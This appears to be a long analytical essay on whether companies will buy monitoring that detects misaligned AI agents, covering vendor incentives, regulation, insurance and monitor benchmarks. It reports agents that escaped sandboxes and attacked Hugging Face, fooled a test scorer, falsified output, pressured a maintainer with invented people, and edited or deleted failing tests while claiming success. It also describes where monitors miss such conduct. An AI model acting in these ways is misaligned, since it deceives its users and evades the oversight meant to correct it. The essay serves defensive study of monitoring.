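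Better models may have the opposite effect if companies trust them with more. Suppose the chance of harm falls from 50% to 5%, and the company responds by giving its agents enough extra access to raise the potential loss from $10 million to $100 million. The formula then gives the same best spend, about $607,000. Demand for monitoring therefore depends on whether companies extend their agents' access faster than the models become reliable. Many users have switched off their agents' permission requests, which suggests that access can grow quickly.

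### Quality that buyers can't observe

Even a customer that wants good monitoring may not be able to recognise it. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, published by the Bank of Canada, models a related problem. In the model, companies invest in security to protect themselves and their clients, but the clients can't observe how much. Companies may try to signal their investment to attract clients, and they end up investing too little. The clients in the model aren't buyers of security software, but those buyers also have to judge protection they can't see.

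A security team notices a monitoring tool's false positives every day, because somebody has to deal with them, but it learns about a missed attack only if the damage is discovered some other way.

Suppose a company's agents do one seriously harmful thing a year, and the company is choosing between a tool that catches 90% of such actions and one that catches 50%. Over three years, the better tool has a 73% chance of catching all three actions, and the worse one has about a 13% chance, so the worse tool might look perfect through luck. If the tool catches nothing, the company may conclude that its agents have behaved well. By contrast, if one tool raises 10 false alerts a day and the other raises 100, the company will see the difference by the end of the first day.

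Vendors therefore have a strong reason to reduce false positives and a weaker one to reduce misses. Anthropic faced this choice with auto mode, whose second check greatly reduced false positives but let more overeager actions through. A customer that knew only how often the product interrupted its developers would have thought the change had no downside.

Buyers can compare features shown in a demonstration or an advertisement more easily than they can compare detection rates. CrowdStrike (2026) promoted a new "AI Kill Switch" in Falcon Guardian, its product for securing AI agents, in a November 3 announcement whose headline promised both "security and safety". A way to stop agents quickly is valuable, as OpenAI's slow response on July 19 shows. But it helps only after someone has realised that an agent needs stopping, and buyers who have seen the switch demonstrated still don't know how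 often the product would detect a problem in time.

Large customers can test a monitoring tool by planting synthetic attacks in their own systems and counting how many it reports. Few smaller companies have the staff to do this, so the rest may have to rely on tests run by the vendor, which has an interest in good results.

### A monitor bought as proof of diligence

Some customers may care more about showing that they have a monitor than about what it detects. After an incident, executives have to explain themselves to shareholders, and perhaps to regulators, insurers or a court. A well-known product helps them argue that they took reasonable care, even if it missed the attack.

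The person choosing the product may have this motive even when the company doesn't. A security chief takes the blame if an unfamiliar tool fails, but can say that everyone else made the same choice if the market leader's tool fails. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that their formula leaves out conflicts of interest between security chiefs and senior managers.

A customer with this motive wants reports, certificates and a long list of covered threats. It may not want a very sensitive monitor, because an alert that nobody investigated could later become evidence against the company. Someone trying to catch a misaligned agent would want weak signals kept and checked. Hugging Face, for example, detected its intruder by combining several such signals.

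Still, a monitor bought mainly for appearances can have some value. It usually keeps logs that investigators can use after an incident. Auditors can also push a company to monitor agents that it would otherwise have ignored. But if they check only that monitoring exists, the company has no reason to pay for better detection.

### What the market figures show

Companies are already buying products for AI agents. On November 23, 2026, CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, said that Falcon Guardian had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions (24/7 Wall St., *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal*, 2026, and related coverage). It did so within its first year.

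This is fast growth from a small base. CrowdStrike's total recurring revenue was $6.26 billion at the end of October, according to secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. Falcon Guardian therefore accounts for about 1.6% of the total.

The company's overall growth has also accelerated. CrowdStrike (2026) reported on June 3 that it had added $256 million of recurring revenue in the quarter to April 30, 32% more than a year earlier. In the quarter to October 31, it added $419 million, an increase of 58%.

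Much of this demand seems to come from fear of attackers who use AI. Kurtz called the spring quarter "the Mythos moment", after Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. *CrowdStrike Is 'Cybersecurity's Infrastructure Layer' For AI Era* (Alspach, 2026) reports that he again linked CrowdStrike's growth to Mythos on an August 26 call with analysts. A company that buys protection against hackers with powerful AI models may also get some protection against its own agents, but the figures don't show whether it wanted that protection.

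Customers also increasingly buy CrowdStrike's products in bundles. 24/7 Wall St. attributes the autumn growth to customers moving more of their security to CrowdStrike under a flexible licence that covers many products. A company that receives agent monitoring as part of a larger contract may not have judged it worth the price. But bundles could bring agent monitoring to companies that wouldn't have bought it separately.

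Vendors are spending heavily on acquisitions. Earlier in November, CrowdStrike announced that it would buy two AI security companies, Fiddler AI and Dreadnode. On November 23, it agreed to buy Zscaler, a network security company, for about $43.9 billion in shares. CrowdStrike explained the Zscaler deal partly by the spread of AI agents, and George Kurtz of CrowdStrike said of the network, "Now it connects agents to data" (Otto, 2026, *CrowdStrike agrees to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion in network security expansion*).

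CrowdStrike's software records what an agent does on a computer, while Zscaler's software controls what the agent can reach over the network. CrowdStrike plans to combine its records with Zscaler's, so that a security team could follow an agent from a command on a laptop to the service it contacted. That would help with harm that crosses from one system to another. It would do little to reveal a false report or a subtle flaw in code, since neither needs an unusual network connection.

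Most of what CrowdStrike is buying in Zscaler is an established network security business, so the price doesn't measure demand for agent monitoring. CrowdStrike says the deal will enlarge its potential market by more than $185 billion, but this is its own estimate of what customers might spend, and it has an interest in persuading its shareholders that the deal is good. Regulators and Zscaler's shareholders still have to approve the deal, which the companies expect to complete between August 2027 and January 2028.

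These figures support the first part of Hobbhahn's argument, that companies will pay for tools that watch their agents. They don't break down spending by threat (hijacking, leaks or misalignment) or separate sales to AI developers and governments from sales to ordinary companies. Renewals would be better evidence that customers value the tools, because a company that renews has had time to see how well the product works. Falcon Guardian is still in its first year, so few of its customers can have decided whether to renew.

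## Can laws, standards and insurers widen what companies buy?

Outside requirements can make companies pay for monitoring that their own losses don't justify, but few existing requirements cover monitoring that would catch a misaligned model. Three American states require the largest AI developers to publish their safety practices and report certain incidents, but none requires monitoring as such. The EU's code of practice comes closer to requiring it. Insurers were paying for ransomware attacks, so they persuaded many companies to install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, but they have few comparable claims from misaligned AI.

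### What a fine does to the budget

Fines, lawsuits and higher insurance premiums cost a company money when its AI harms other people. Gordon and Loeb's formula can be used to estimate the effect roughly. In the invented example, a company that stood to lose $10 million should spend about $607,000 on monitoring. If the harm were also certain to bring a $1 million fine, the best amount to spend would rise by only about $35,000.

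The same fine would have a larger effect on a company that bore only $200,000 of the loss, as might happen with sabotaged safety research. It would raise that company's best spend from nothing to about $145,000. The best spend for society was about $7 million in both cases, so a fine of this size would close very little of the gap.

A requirement can also specify what to buy. If an insurer requires EDR, the company installs it regardless of the formula's result. This can direct money towards preventing harms the company would have ignored, provided whoever wrote the requirement had those harms in mind.

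### Three American state laws

California's SB 53 (2025) has applied since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

All three laws apply to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A bank that rents a model to handle customers' accounts has no duties under these laws, so the laws don't directly affect what most customers of security vendors buy.

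Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they identify incidents and how they handle the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" when their own staff use it. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Internal use deserves this attention because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI had not released.

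The laws share a definition of a "critical safety incident", which a developer has to report. Any of these events counts:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. The laws define such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident could be a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user.
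- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

The rule on deception describes covert misalignment quite well, and it doesn't require that anyone has already been harmed. But it covers only deception of the frontier developer. If an agent misled the bank that was renting it and disabled the bank's own monitoring, that alone wouldn't meet the definition. Nor would deceiving a stranger, as an agent did in the AISI incident when it invented people to pressure a software maintainer.

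It is also unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face would qualify. Nobody has reported deaths, injuries or damage near $1 billion, so it could qualify only under the rule on deception. The agents tried to fool an automated scorer, and their test measured hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests of deception might not apply. A developer could still argue that cheating on a test doesn't show a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the best-documented case of misaligned agents attacking another company might not have to be reported, the state is likely to receive few reports of less serious ones.

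California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. Illinois allows 72 hours from when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and New York uses a similar rule. The reasonable-belief standard makes it harder for a developer to delay its report by putting off deciding whether an incident has occurred. On June 27, for example, OpenAI's responders had confirmed what the agents were doing on the network but hadn't grasped its significance.

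None of these deadlines helps if the developer never notices the deception. A company that doesn't read its models' transcripts will discover fewer reportable incidents than one that does, and the laws set no minimum amount of monitoring. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, SB 53 prescribes no particular standards and simply requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

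The laws do require large developers to follow their own frameworks. If a developer promised to monitor all its internal agents but monitored only some, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations in New York and Illinois. For a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is less than 0.2% of revenue, though a public finding that it broke its own safety rules could cost it more in lost business.

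This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but it also gives a developer's lawyers a reason to keep the promise vague. New York's wording leaves slightly less room for vagueness, because a framework there must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while in California and Illinois it need only describe how the developer "approaches" it.

### What the legislators took out

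Earlier versions of the New York law would have covered more misaligned behaviour. Mondaq describes a version in which reportable incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this suggested the model could cause critical harm. An early State Senate bill would also have required large developers to implement appropriate safeguards against an unreasonable risk of such harm. The amended law contains neither provision.

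Amendments to California's bill similarly limited some kinds of incident to those that result in harm, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Most of the available evidence about misaligned models comes from tests and near misses, so this change excluded many events a regulator could have learned from.

One argument for the narrower definitions is that they limit how many reports a regulator receives. Agents often do things nobody asked for, such as opening a password store to finish a task, and a regulator that received a report of each one would face the same flood of alerts as a security team. But the earlier New York text should already have kept the number down, because it limited reports to events that pointed towards critical harm.

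New York also weakened its enforcement. The final act omits the third-party audits included in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

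### A European code that mentions models copying themselves

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies to models that pose "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. Developers that refuse to sign it still have to meet the act's requirements.

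Developers that sign the code must decide which threats their security should withstand, including insiders. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists the code's four measures against insider threats: checking the backgrounds of people with access to unreleased models, training staff to recognise and report insider threats, looking for tampering in training data, and putting models in sandboxes to reduce the risk of "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights to a computer outside the developer's control.

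The sandbox measure treats the model as a possible insider, which US government definitions don't do. However, it requires containment but not detection. OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes through a shared software server, and the sandboxes produced no alert.

Elsewhere, the code addresses detection by requiring developers to monitor their models after release and gather information about the models' capabilities, tendencies and effects. A developer that also runs products built on its model must monitor the model within those products. Developers must consider the code's examples of suitable methods, which include monitoring hidden chains of thought, but they don't have to adopt any particular one, and the code sets no detection rate.

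This duty begins when a model goes on the market, so it would not have covered the unreleased model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. Other duties in the code, including assessing a model's risks and tracking serious incidents, apply throughout the model's life.

The code also gives outsiders some access to evidence that normally stays with the developer. Developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models and, where available, the models' chains of thought. They must also tell the EU's AI Office about important changes in the risks, and the code gives the example of a chain of thought becoming harder for people to read. OpenAI's chief scientist has described a problem of this kind. With such reports, the office could learn that a monitoring method was becoming less useful before an incident exposed it.

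The code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved. It expressly includes cyberattacks and self-exfiltration, even if nobody is killed or injured. An attack like the one on Hugging Face fits this wording much better than it fits the American definition. The five days would still have started late, because OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the attack.

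| | State laws in California, New York and Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| **Who has duties** | Developers of the largest models, mostly those with revenue above $500 million | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk |
| **Loss of control** | Reportable if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm | No separate category, but a resulting serious breach is reportable |
| **Model deceives its developer** | Reportable if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | No separate category |
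| **Model copies itself out** | Reportable mainly if death or injury results | Reportable as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| **Deadline** | 15 days in California, 72 hours in the other two | Five days for a cybersecurity breach |
| **Duty to monitor** | None as such | After release, with the choice of method left to the developer |
| **Outside checks** | Yearly audit in Illinois from 2028 | Access for independent evaluators |

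### Security standards and harm without an attacker

Standards reach further than these laws because a company of any size can write one into a contract or ask a vendor to meet it. Most AI security standards grew out of work on protecting AI systems from attackers. In 2024, the UK government's *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* stated that its work dealt mainly with security risks to AI, not with safety or with security risks that stem from AI. The resulting *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) justifies a separate code partly by citing poisoned training data and indirect prompt injection, which both involve an outsider. The government intended the code to form the basis of an international standard, which could spread this emphasis on outside attackers.

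US work on agent security in 2026 included misalignment from the start. In January, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards institute, issued a *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. CAISI asked about hostile data that agents read, models that somebody has tampered with, and models that threaten security without any hostile input, for example by exploiting loopholes in their instructions or pursuing misaligned objectives. The request did not require vendors to change their products.

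OWASP, a non-profit organisation best known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. The first entry is the hijacking of an agent's goals, and the last is "rogue agents", which depart from their intended function or authorised scope. The "rogue agents" entry focuses on the harmful behaviour rather than how it began, although OWASP describes these agents as malicious or compromised, which suggests an outsider. A monitor built to detect the behaviour in this entry could therefore be useful against a misaligned model.

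Like some companies, the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, treats agents as insiders. It gives the example of a model that a simulated user asked to break out of a container and send a message. The model did both, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked to.

Lists like these probably influence purchases, because buyers use them as checklists. But a vendor could satisfy the item on rogue agents with only a kill switch. To change what companies get for their money, a standard would have to include a test, such as measuring how many planted cases of misbehaviour a product detects at a fixed false-positive rate.

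### How insurers sold EDR

Cyber insurance shows that a private requirement can spread a security tool quickly. After ransomware claims rose around 2020, insurers began questioning applicants closely about their security. The insurance broker Marsh published a list of 12 controls that insurers looked for and placed EDR among the five most important. A company without it could expect to pay more or struggle to get cover.

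Insurers could do this because they had many claims and could compare them with what each customer had installed. Marsh McLennan, the broker's parent company, made such a comparison in 2023 and found that multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity, worked well only when a company used it for all its critical systems and access.

Application forms don't always capture that difference. In 2022, the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers, which had closely examined the manufacturer's multi-factor authentication only after the attack, alleged that the company had misstated how widely it used it. The manufacturer agreed to the cancellation.

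Misaligned AI is harder to insure in this way. There have been few incidents outside tests, so insurers can't yet tell which monitors reduce losses. A fault shared by every copy of a model could also produce claims from thousands of customers at once, and insurers prefer risks that rarely affect all their customers together. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. An exclusion gives the insured company a reason to be careful, because it bears the whole loss, but leaves the insurer with no reason to inspect the company's monitoring.

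Insurers' incentives also depend on legal liability. If an agent leaks customers' details and the customers can sue, a liability insurer may have to pay, so it will want to prevent the leak. If an agent sabotages safety research and nobody can trace the later harm to the sabotage, no claim will affect the premium. And insurers pay nothing for damage above the policy limit.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up launched in 2025, is trying to produce the missing evidence. It combines insurance for AI agents with a standard called AIUC-1 and audits against that standard. AIUC-1 covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Certification involves repeated technical tests of the agent and a document review.

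An insurer that asks whether a company has EDR learns only that the company has bought a tool. AIUC's tests can show how an agent responds to attempted misuse, and whether it invents facts or takes unsafe actions. These are mostly failures that customers would notice and complain about. A covertly misaligned model might behave well during a test, and a certificate can become outdated when the company replaces the underlying model. AIUC can lose money if a product it certifies causes insured losses, so it has more reason than most certifiers to make its tests hard, but only for the kinds of harm it insures.

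### Compliance without detection

The main objection to all these requirements is that they reward documents and installed tools, because those are easier to check than how well the monitoring detects misbehavior. A developer in California can comply fully with a framework that commits it to very little. A customer can satisfy its insurer by installing EDR, then exempt its coding agents from the rules that interrupt them most often.

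Vendors are already selling products to meet this demand. Airia, which sells AI governance software, presents the Illinois law as a reason to buy systems that generate "compliance evidence as a byproduct of normal operations". But a company could have complete records of an agent's work and still not notice that the agent had sabotaged it.

Supporters of regulation can reply that independent audits expose this kind of gap. Illinois's SB 315 is the first American law to require third-party audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move "from transparency to verification".

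From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on what the audit finds. The auditor can see unredacted documents, reports any important departures from the law's requirements and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

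Auditing would make it harder for a developer to claim monitoring that it doesn't carry out. However, the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law, which includes following its own framework. The auditor can check a commitment to read a stated share of agents' transcripts, but a developer whose framework promises only "appropriate monitoring" might pass with a poor monitor.

Incident reports can reveal failures that an audit of procedures misses, because an incident shows what the monitoring didn't stop. The EU code requires a developer to analyse the incident's root cause in its report and describe any safety measures that failed or that the model got round. The developer also has to include patterns from earlier monitoring, such as near misses, that were probably connected to the incident. Under these rules, OpenAI would have had to explain the May sightings and the June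 27 alert in a report on the July attack if its monitoring had connected them with the attack.

The American states require much less. A report needs little more than the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short description. The reports are exempt from public records laws. The states will publish only anonymised, combined summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Secrecy may encourage developers to report, and it keeps useful details from attackers. But a company choosing a monitoring product won't learn from these summaries which products failed.

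New York could correct part of this without passing another law. The RAISE Act lets the state office that administers it consider further reporting requirements, including about what happened after an incident. The office could ask large developers for the figures that GovAI recommends, such as the share of synthetic attacks that reach a human reviewer. Developers with poor figures would then have to publish or submit them, which would give them a reason to spend money on improving them.

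## How can safety researchers influence what is sold?

Safety researchers can probably change what vendors sell fastest by working out how to measure detection rates, because regulators and insurers can demand good rates only if somebody knows how to measure them. Researchers have made some progress in measuring how well monitoring detects harm that looks like an intrusion, but much less for harm that looks like ordinary work. They can also start companies, help investigate incidents, advise government buyers and try to persuade security professionals that dealing with misaligned models is part of their job.

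### Starting a company

Researchers who run their own company can build misalignment detection into a product that customers buy for other reasons. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company committed to a public purpose. It expected demand for its work to outgrow what a non-profit could supply. Investors paid for a separate product team.

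Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, had warned that such companies can drift towards whatever sells best. Apollo therefore reserved two board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for AI forecasts, took the first seat, and the second will not exist until the board expands. The board had three seats at the time and the announcement mentions no veto, so the other two directors could presumably outvote him.

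The product, Watcher, monitors coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. When it launched in February, Apollo Research promised in *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) that Watcher would detect more than 20 kinds of failure, including deception. According to Apollo Research's later guide, *Watcher*, the default security monitor for whole sessions scores nine kinds of harm, including leaked credentials, insecure code and prompt injection, but not deception. The monitor grades harm by its consequences for the organisation, so an agent that falsely reported a successful test could score low on all nine. Customers can add their own categories, but many will probably keep the defaults.

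The part of Watcher that blocks actions before they run comes closer to looking for misalignment. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* lists 13 kinds of failure, including "oversight subversion", such as switching off logging. A model scores each action from 1 to 10 by how much control the user would lose. An action can score highly because it does damage or because it shows that the agent is no longer guided by the user's intentions. For example, if an agent gives itself lasting administrator rights, that action scores 8 even if nothing has been broken. The default settings block any action that scores 6 or higher.

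Apollo deliberately reserves its blocking monitor for harm that is immediate and hard to undo, which excludes most work-like harm. A reviewer can find a flaw in new code before anyone uses it, and a slower monitor can catch an exaggerated research result a few minutes later. This division is sensible, but it depends on a slower monitor that checks for dishonesty, and the default one apparently doesn't.

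Apollo Research has kept some misalignment detection in Watcher, the monitoring product it sells. It mainly advertises protection against what customers already fear, and its *Watcher is now self-serve* promotes a free version with examples of leaked secrets and wrecked infrastructure. But Watcher still compares each action with the user's request, which endpoint software can't do. Apollo says Watcher monitors trillions of tokens a month at fast-growing agent companies and multinationals, but doesn't say how many of those customers have switched on checks for deception.

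Watcher also lets customers use one company's model to check another's. Apollo sells this as an advantage over the developers' own products, having found that Claude models can be too trusting of their own reasoning. However, Watcher Live's default setting uses a Claude model to make the final decision, so a customer whose agents run on Claude would have to change the setting to get an independent final check.

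Luthien, a two-person start-up, is at a much earlier stage. It wants to turn Redwood Research's methods for controlling untrusted models into software that sits between a coding agent and the model behind it. In a plan updated in February 2026, Luthien reported nine interviews with developers, 65 potential users and early talks about a pilot with a consulting firm. It had no data on whether users stayed or whether the product worked. Like Apollo, Luthien changed from a non-profit to a public benefit corporation, partly because it found that grants arrived more slowly than the market changed.

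In Luthien's interviews, developers repeatedly complained about agents that delete a test they can't pass and then claim success. These agents behave almost the same way as the one that edits a test so that a broken web page passes. The complaints are encouraging because they show that customers want protection from some harm that looks like work, at least when they have caught an agent doing it.

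Luthien also describes a conflict between its two intended markets. Ordinary developers want to work faster and find any false alarm annoying, so they will accept little more than warnings. An AI developer worried about scheming might accept more false alarms, blocked actions and human audits. Luthien plans to win trust in the first market and then move to the second. Its founders have "medium" confidence that developers will adopt the software, but less that anyone will adapt the methods to more dangerous settings.

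Two other companies earn money from safety work in a different way. *The case for AGI safety products* describes Irregular as a maker of tests and products that combine AI with computer security, and places Gray Swan between security and red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Irregular's customers include OpenAI, for which it tests hacking ability. Its MegaCorp study examined agents that broke rules to finish ordinary jobs, but testing what a model can do doesn't necessarily give customers a way to notice when the model does it.

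A company also influences only its own customers unless competitors copy it, and customers have trouble judging what they are buying. Apollo acknowledges that security buyers can't easily estimate the value of a prevented failure, and is working on ways to do so.

### A test that buyers can use

Buyers cannot tell from Apollo's and OpenAI's results which product is better, because each company ran its own test. Watcher Live caught 92.9% of the serious failures in Apollo's test and blocked none of the harmless actions. The test used 1,965 actions from 900 coding sessions, into which an automated process had inserted failures. OpenAI measures the safety of auto-review on its own modified data, because its real traffic contains too few of the dangerous actions it cares about.

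The test also measured the false-positive rate imprecisely. It included fewer than 2,000 actions, so a product that flagged no harmless actions in the test could still wrongly flag one in every 650. The hypothetical company whose agents take 10 million actions a day needed a rate of about one in a million. To demonstrate that rate, a product would have to process roughly 3 million harmless actions without flagging any.

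In a shared test, the testers would run every product on the same transcripts, some containing misbehaviour, and publish how much of the misbehaviour each product missed. To make the results comparable, they would set all the products to raise the same number of false alerts.

Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) shows how researchers could build a test for monitors. In the study, 16 AI models scored 2,904 transcripts, made by inserting failures into real coding sessions. There were five kinds of failure: exposed credentials, exposed personal data, unwanted deletions, ignored instructions, and a broad group of other security problems. Nearly every model judged deletions more accurately than other failures, and most did worst on ignored instructions. That weakness matters for detecting misaligned AI because an agent that ignores instructions may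 otherwise seem to be doing normal work.

The models also disagreed about individual cases, such as one where a user asked an agent to fix a bug and write tests, and the agent ran a full process on live data. Apollo's reference score was 8 out of 10. One Claude model gave it 2 because the fix worked and nothing crashed, while two GPT models gave it 7. Two products with the same alert threshold could therefore treat this case differently just because they use different models. Models from the same developer often made similar errors, and averaging scores from different developers' models worked better than asking one model repeatedly.

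The study compared models, not commercial products, and used other AI models to produce the reference scores. Apollo refined the scoring process until it agreed with the researchers' judgement in 99 of 100 cases they checked, but the scoring models could still share a bias with the models being tested. All the failures were synthetic, and only 45 transcripts contained a failure of the highest severity.

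A test of harm that looks like ordinary work needs stronger evidence of what happened. Apollo Research suggests using tasks with a hidden side task that software can check. Suppose an agent must repair a web page that fails a test. The testers keep a private copy of the original test and run it on the finished page. If the page fails but the agent has changed the public test and reported success, the testers can label the transcript as harmful without relying on an AI model's opinion.

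A useful set would need several other features:

- **The user's request and the state of the project.** A changed test is harmful in one case and correct in another, where the user has asked for an outdated test to be replaced.
- **Honest twins.** Each sabotaged transcript should have a version in which the agent does the same job properly, and another in which it makes an innocent mistake. Otherwise a product could score well by flagging every edited test.
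- **Long sessions.** Some harm should depend on two steps that are hours apart, with plenty of ordinary work between them.
- **Separate results for each kind of harm.** A single average could hide a product that catches every deletion and misses every false report. With 300 cases of one kind, a measured miss rate of 10% would probably be within about 3.5 percentage points of the true rate.
- **Private cases that change regularly.** Vendors would otherwise tune their products to the published ones.

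The testers should also report what each product could read, because a buyer may not be able to provide the agent's reasoning.

Outside testing has already improved at least one product. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a trial campaign against Claude Code's auto mode and reports that Anthropic implemented Apollo's recommendations. But Anthropic had invited the test. Other security vendors can refuse to be tested, and some software licences forbid customers to publish test results. Large customers could overcome this by not buying from vendors that refuse.

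Someone also has to run the test. Apollo has the experience, but it sells its own monitor and is moving away from testing other companies' monitors from outside. METR sells no monitor, and in August it said it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months for work that includes evaluating monitoring systems.

### Investigating incidents together

Security vendors learn from attacks. Elastic, for example, matched the stages of the attack on Hugging Face to its detection rules using only public accounts. Safety researchers could make sure that such accounts also explain the agents' behaviour, so that vendors can use them to build products for cases where the fault lies in the model.

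OpenAI asked CrowdStrike and other advisers to check its understanding of what the models had done inside its own network and Hugging Face's, and of the effects on third parties, while METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' reasoning and collaboration (OpenAI, 2026). The researchers' findings informed OpenAI's report, but METR didn't see the report before publication and wasn't tasked with checking OpenAI's claims.

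A joint investigation could put the security logs and the transcripts on one timeline. The logs would show which machine an agent reached and when, and the transcripts would show what the user had asked for and why the agent went further. Investigators could also use each record to correct the other. METR had to reconstruct its timestamps, and some of the transcripts contained falsified output, which independent logs could expose.

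Investigators could then search the model's other runs for the same reasoning and find attempts that had not set off an alarm. For example, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into outside systems in January, and Anthropic discovered this only in August, through a review of stored transcripts.

The most useful result for vendors would be a list of the earliest warning signs at each stage and the kind of record where each one appeared. CrowdStrike or Elastic could write detection rules for the signs found in logs, and makers of transcript monitors could use the rest. If a sign appeared only in the agents' reasoning, buyers would see what they lose when a developer keeps that reasoning private.

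METR wants such investigations to look for causes as well. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has asked AI companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. METR's earlier Frontier Risk Report documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

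METR wants investigators to find out what motivated the agents, whether the agents tried to deceive people, and whether they would have behaved worse in other circumstances. It also wants them to examine whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. Investigators would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR also suggests shorter ones that establish the basic facts first.

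The Hugging Face investigation fell well short of this, and the researchers couldn't trace the behaviour to its origin in training. They did gain more access over time. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice, the second time with a fuller set of transcripts, after they pointed out gaps in the data.

This route depends on the goodwill of the company under investigation. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed METR to publish only 30 word for word, many fewer than a vendor building a detector would have wanted.

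### What a government buyer could ask for

Governments can influence products by writing requirements into their contracts, and vendors that add a feature to meet a large agency's requirement may offer it to all their customers. The US military would be an influential customer. Pistillo and colleagues note that military staff build AI agents on its GenAI.mil platform, and that these agents may work with its most sensitive unclassified data.

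Their memo recommends that the government monitor models continuously while they work, report attempted misbehaviour and block it promptly. An agency would define in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model from access, and how to withdraw that access. It would keep checking a model's reliability after purchase.

A contract would have to be more specific than "continuous monitoring", because a vendor could meet that demand with software that looks only for hijacking. An agency could require the vendor to publish its results on a shared test, including results on harmful actions that resemble normal work. It could also reserve the right to plant its own synthetic attacks, and require a way to find and stop every agent that uses a particular model.

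Researchers have gained access to the people who could write such rules. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announced an office in Washington, partly to work on government purchasing. On September 30, Hobbhahn testified to the US Senate about misaligned AI, and METR's president, Chris Painter, gave its written evidence on agent incidents. METR also belongs to a consortium run by the US standards institute and gives technical support to the EU's AI Office. In January, the institute's AI centre asked how to secure agents, including models with misaligned objectives, so researchers have a chance to argue for a standard that covers such models.

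The effect on official rules is harder to find. CISA's September guide still didn't treat AI systems as insiders, and October's federal advice on rogue agents was voluntary. Apollo, which recommends that governments monitor models, also has an interest in the outcome because it sells a product that monitors agents. The recommendation could still be right, but a requirement would be more credible if it specified a test that any vendor could take.

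### Two professions and one attack

Safety researchers tend to use "AI security" to mean protecting people from a powerful model that may be misaligned. Security professionals usually mean protecting their employer's AI tools from attackers, or using AI to defend their employer's network.

The two groups also drew different lessons from the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from IANS, a company that advises security teams, focused on missed warnings and weak governance. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI concluded that the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

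The security professionals have a good case, but their explanation is incomplete. OpenAI had an alert two weeks before the break-in, and stopping the run then would probably have prevented the break-in, even if the team knew nothing about the agents' motives. But OpenAI's repairs on July 5 were standard security work, and they didn't last because the restarted tests used agents that behaved the same way.

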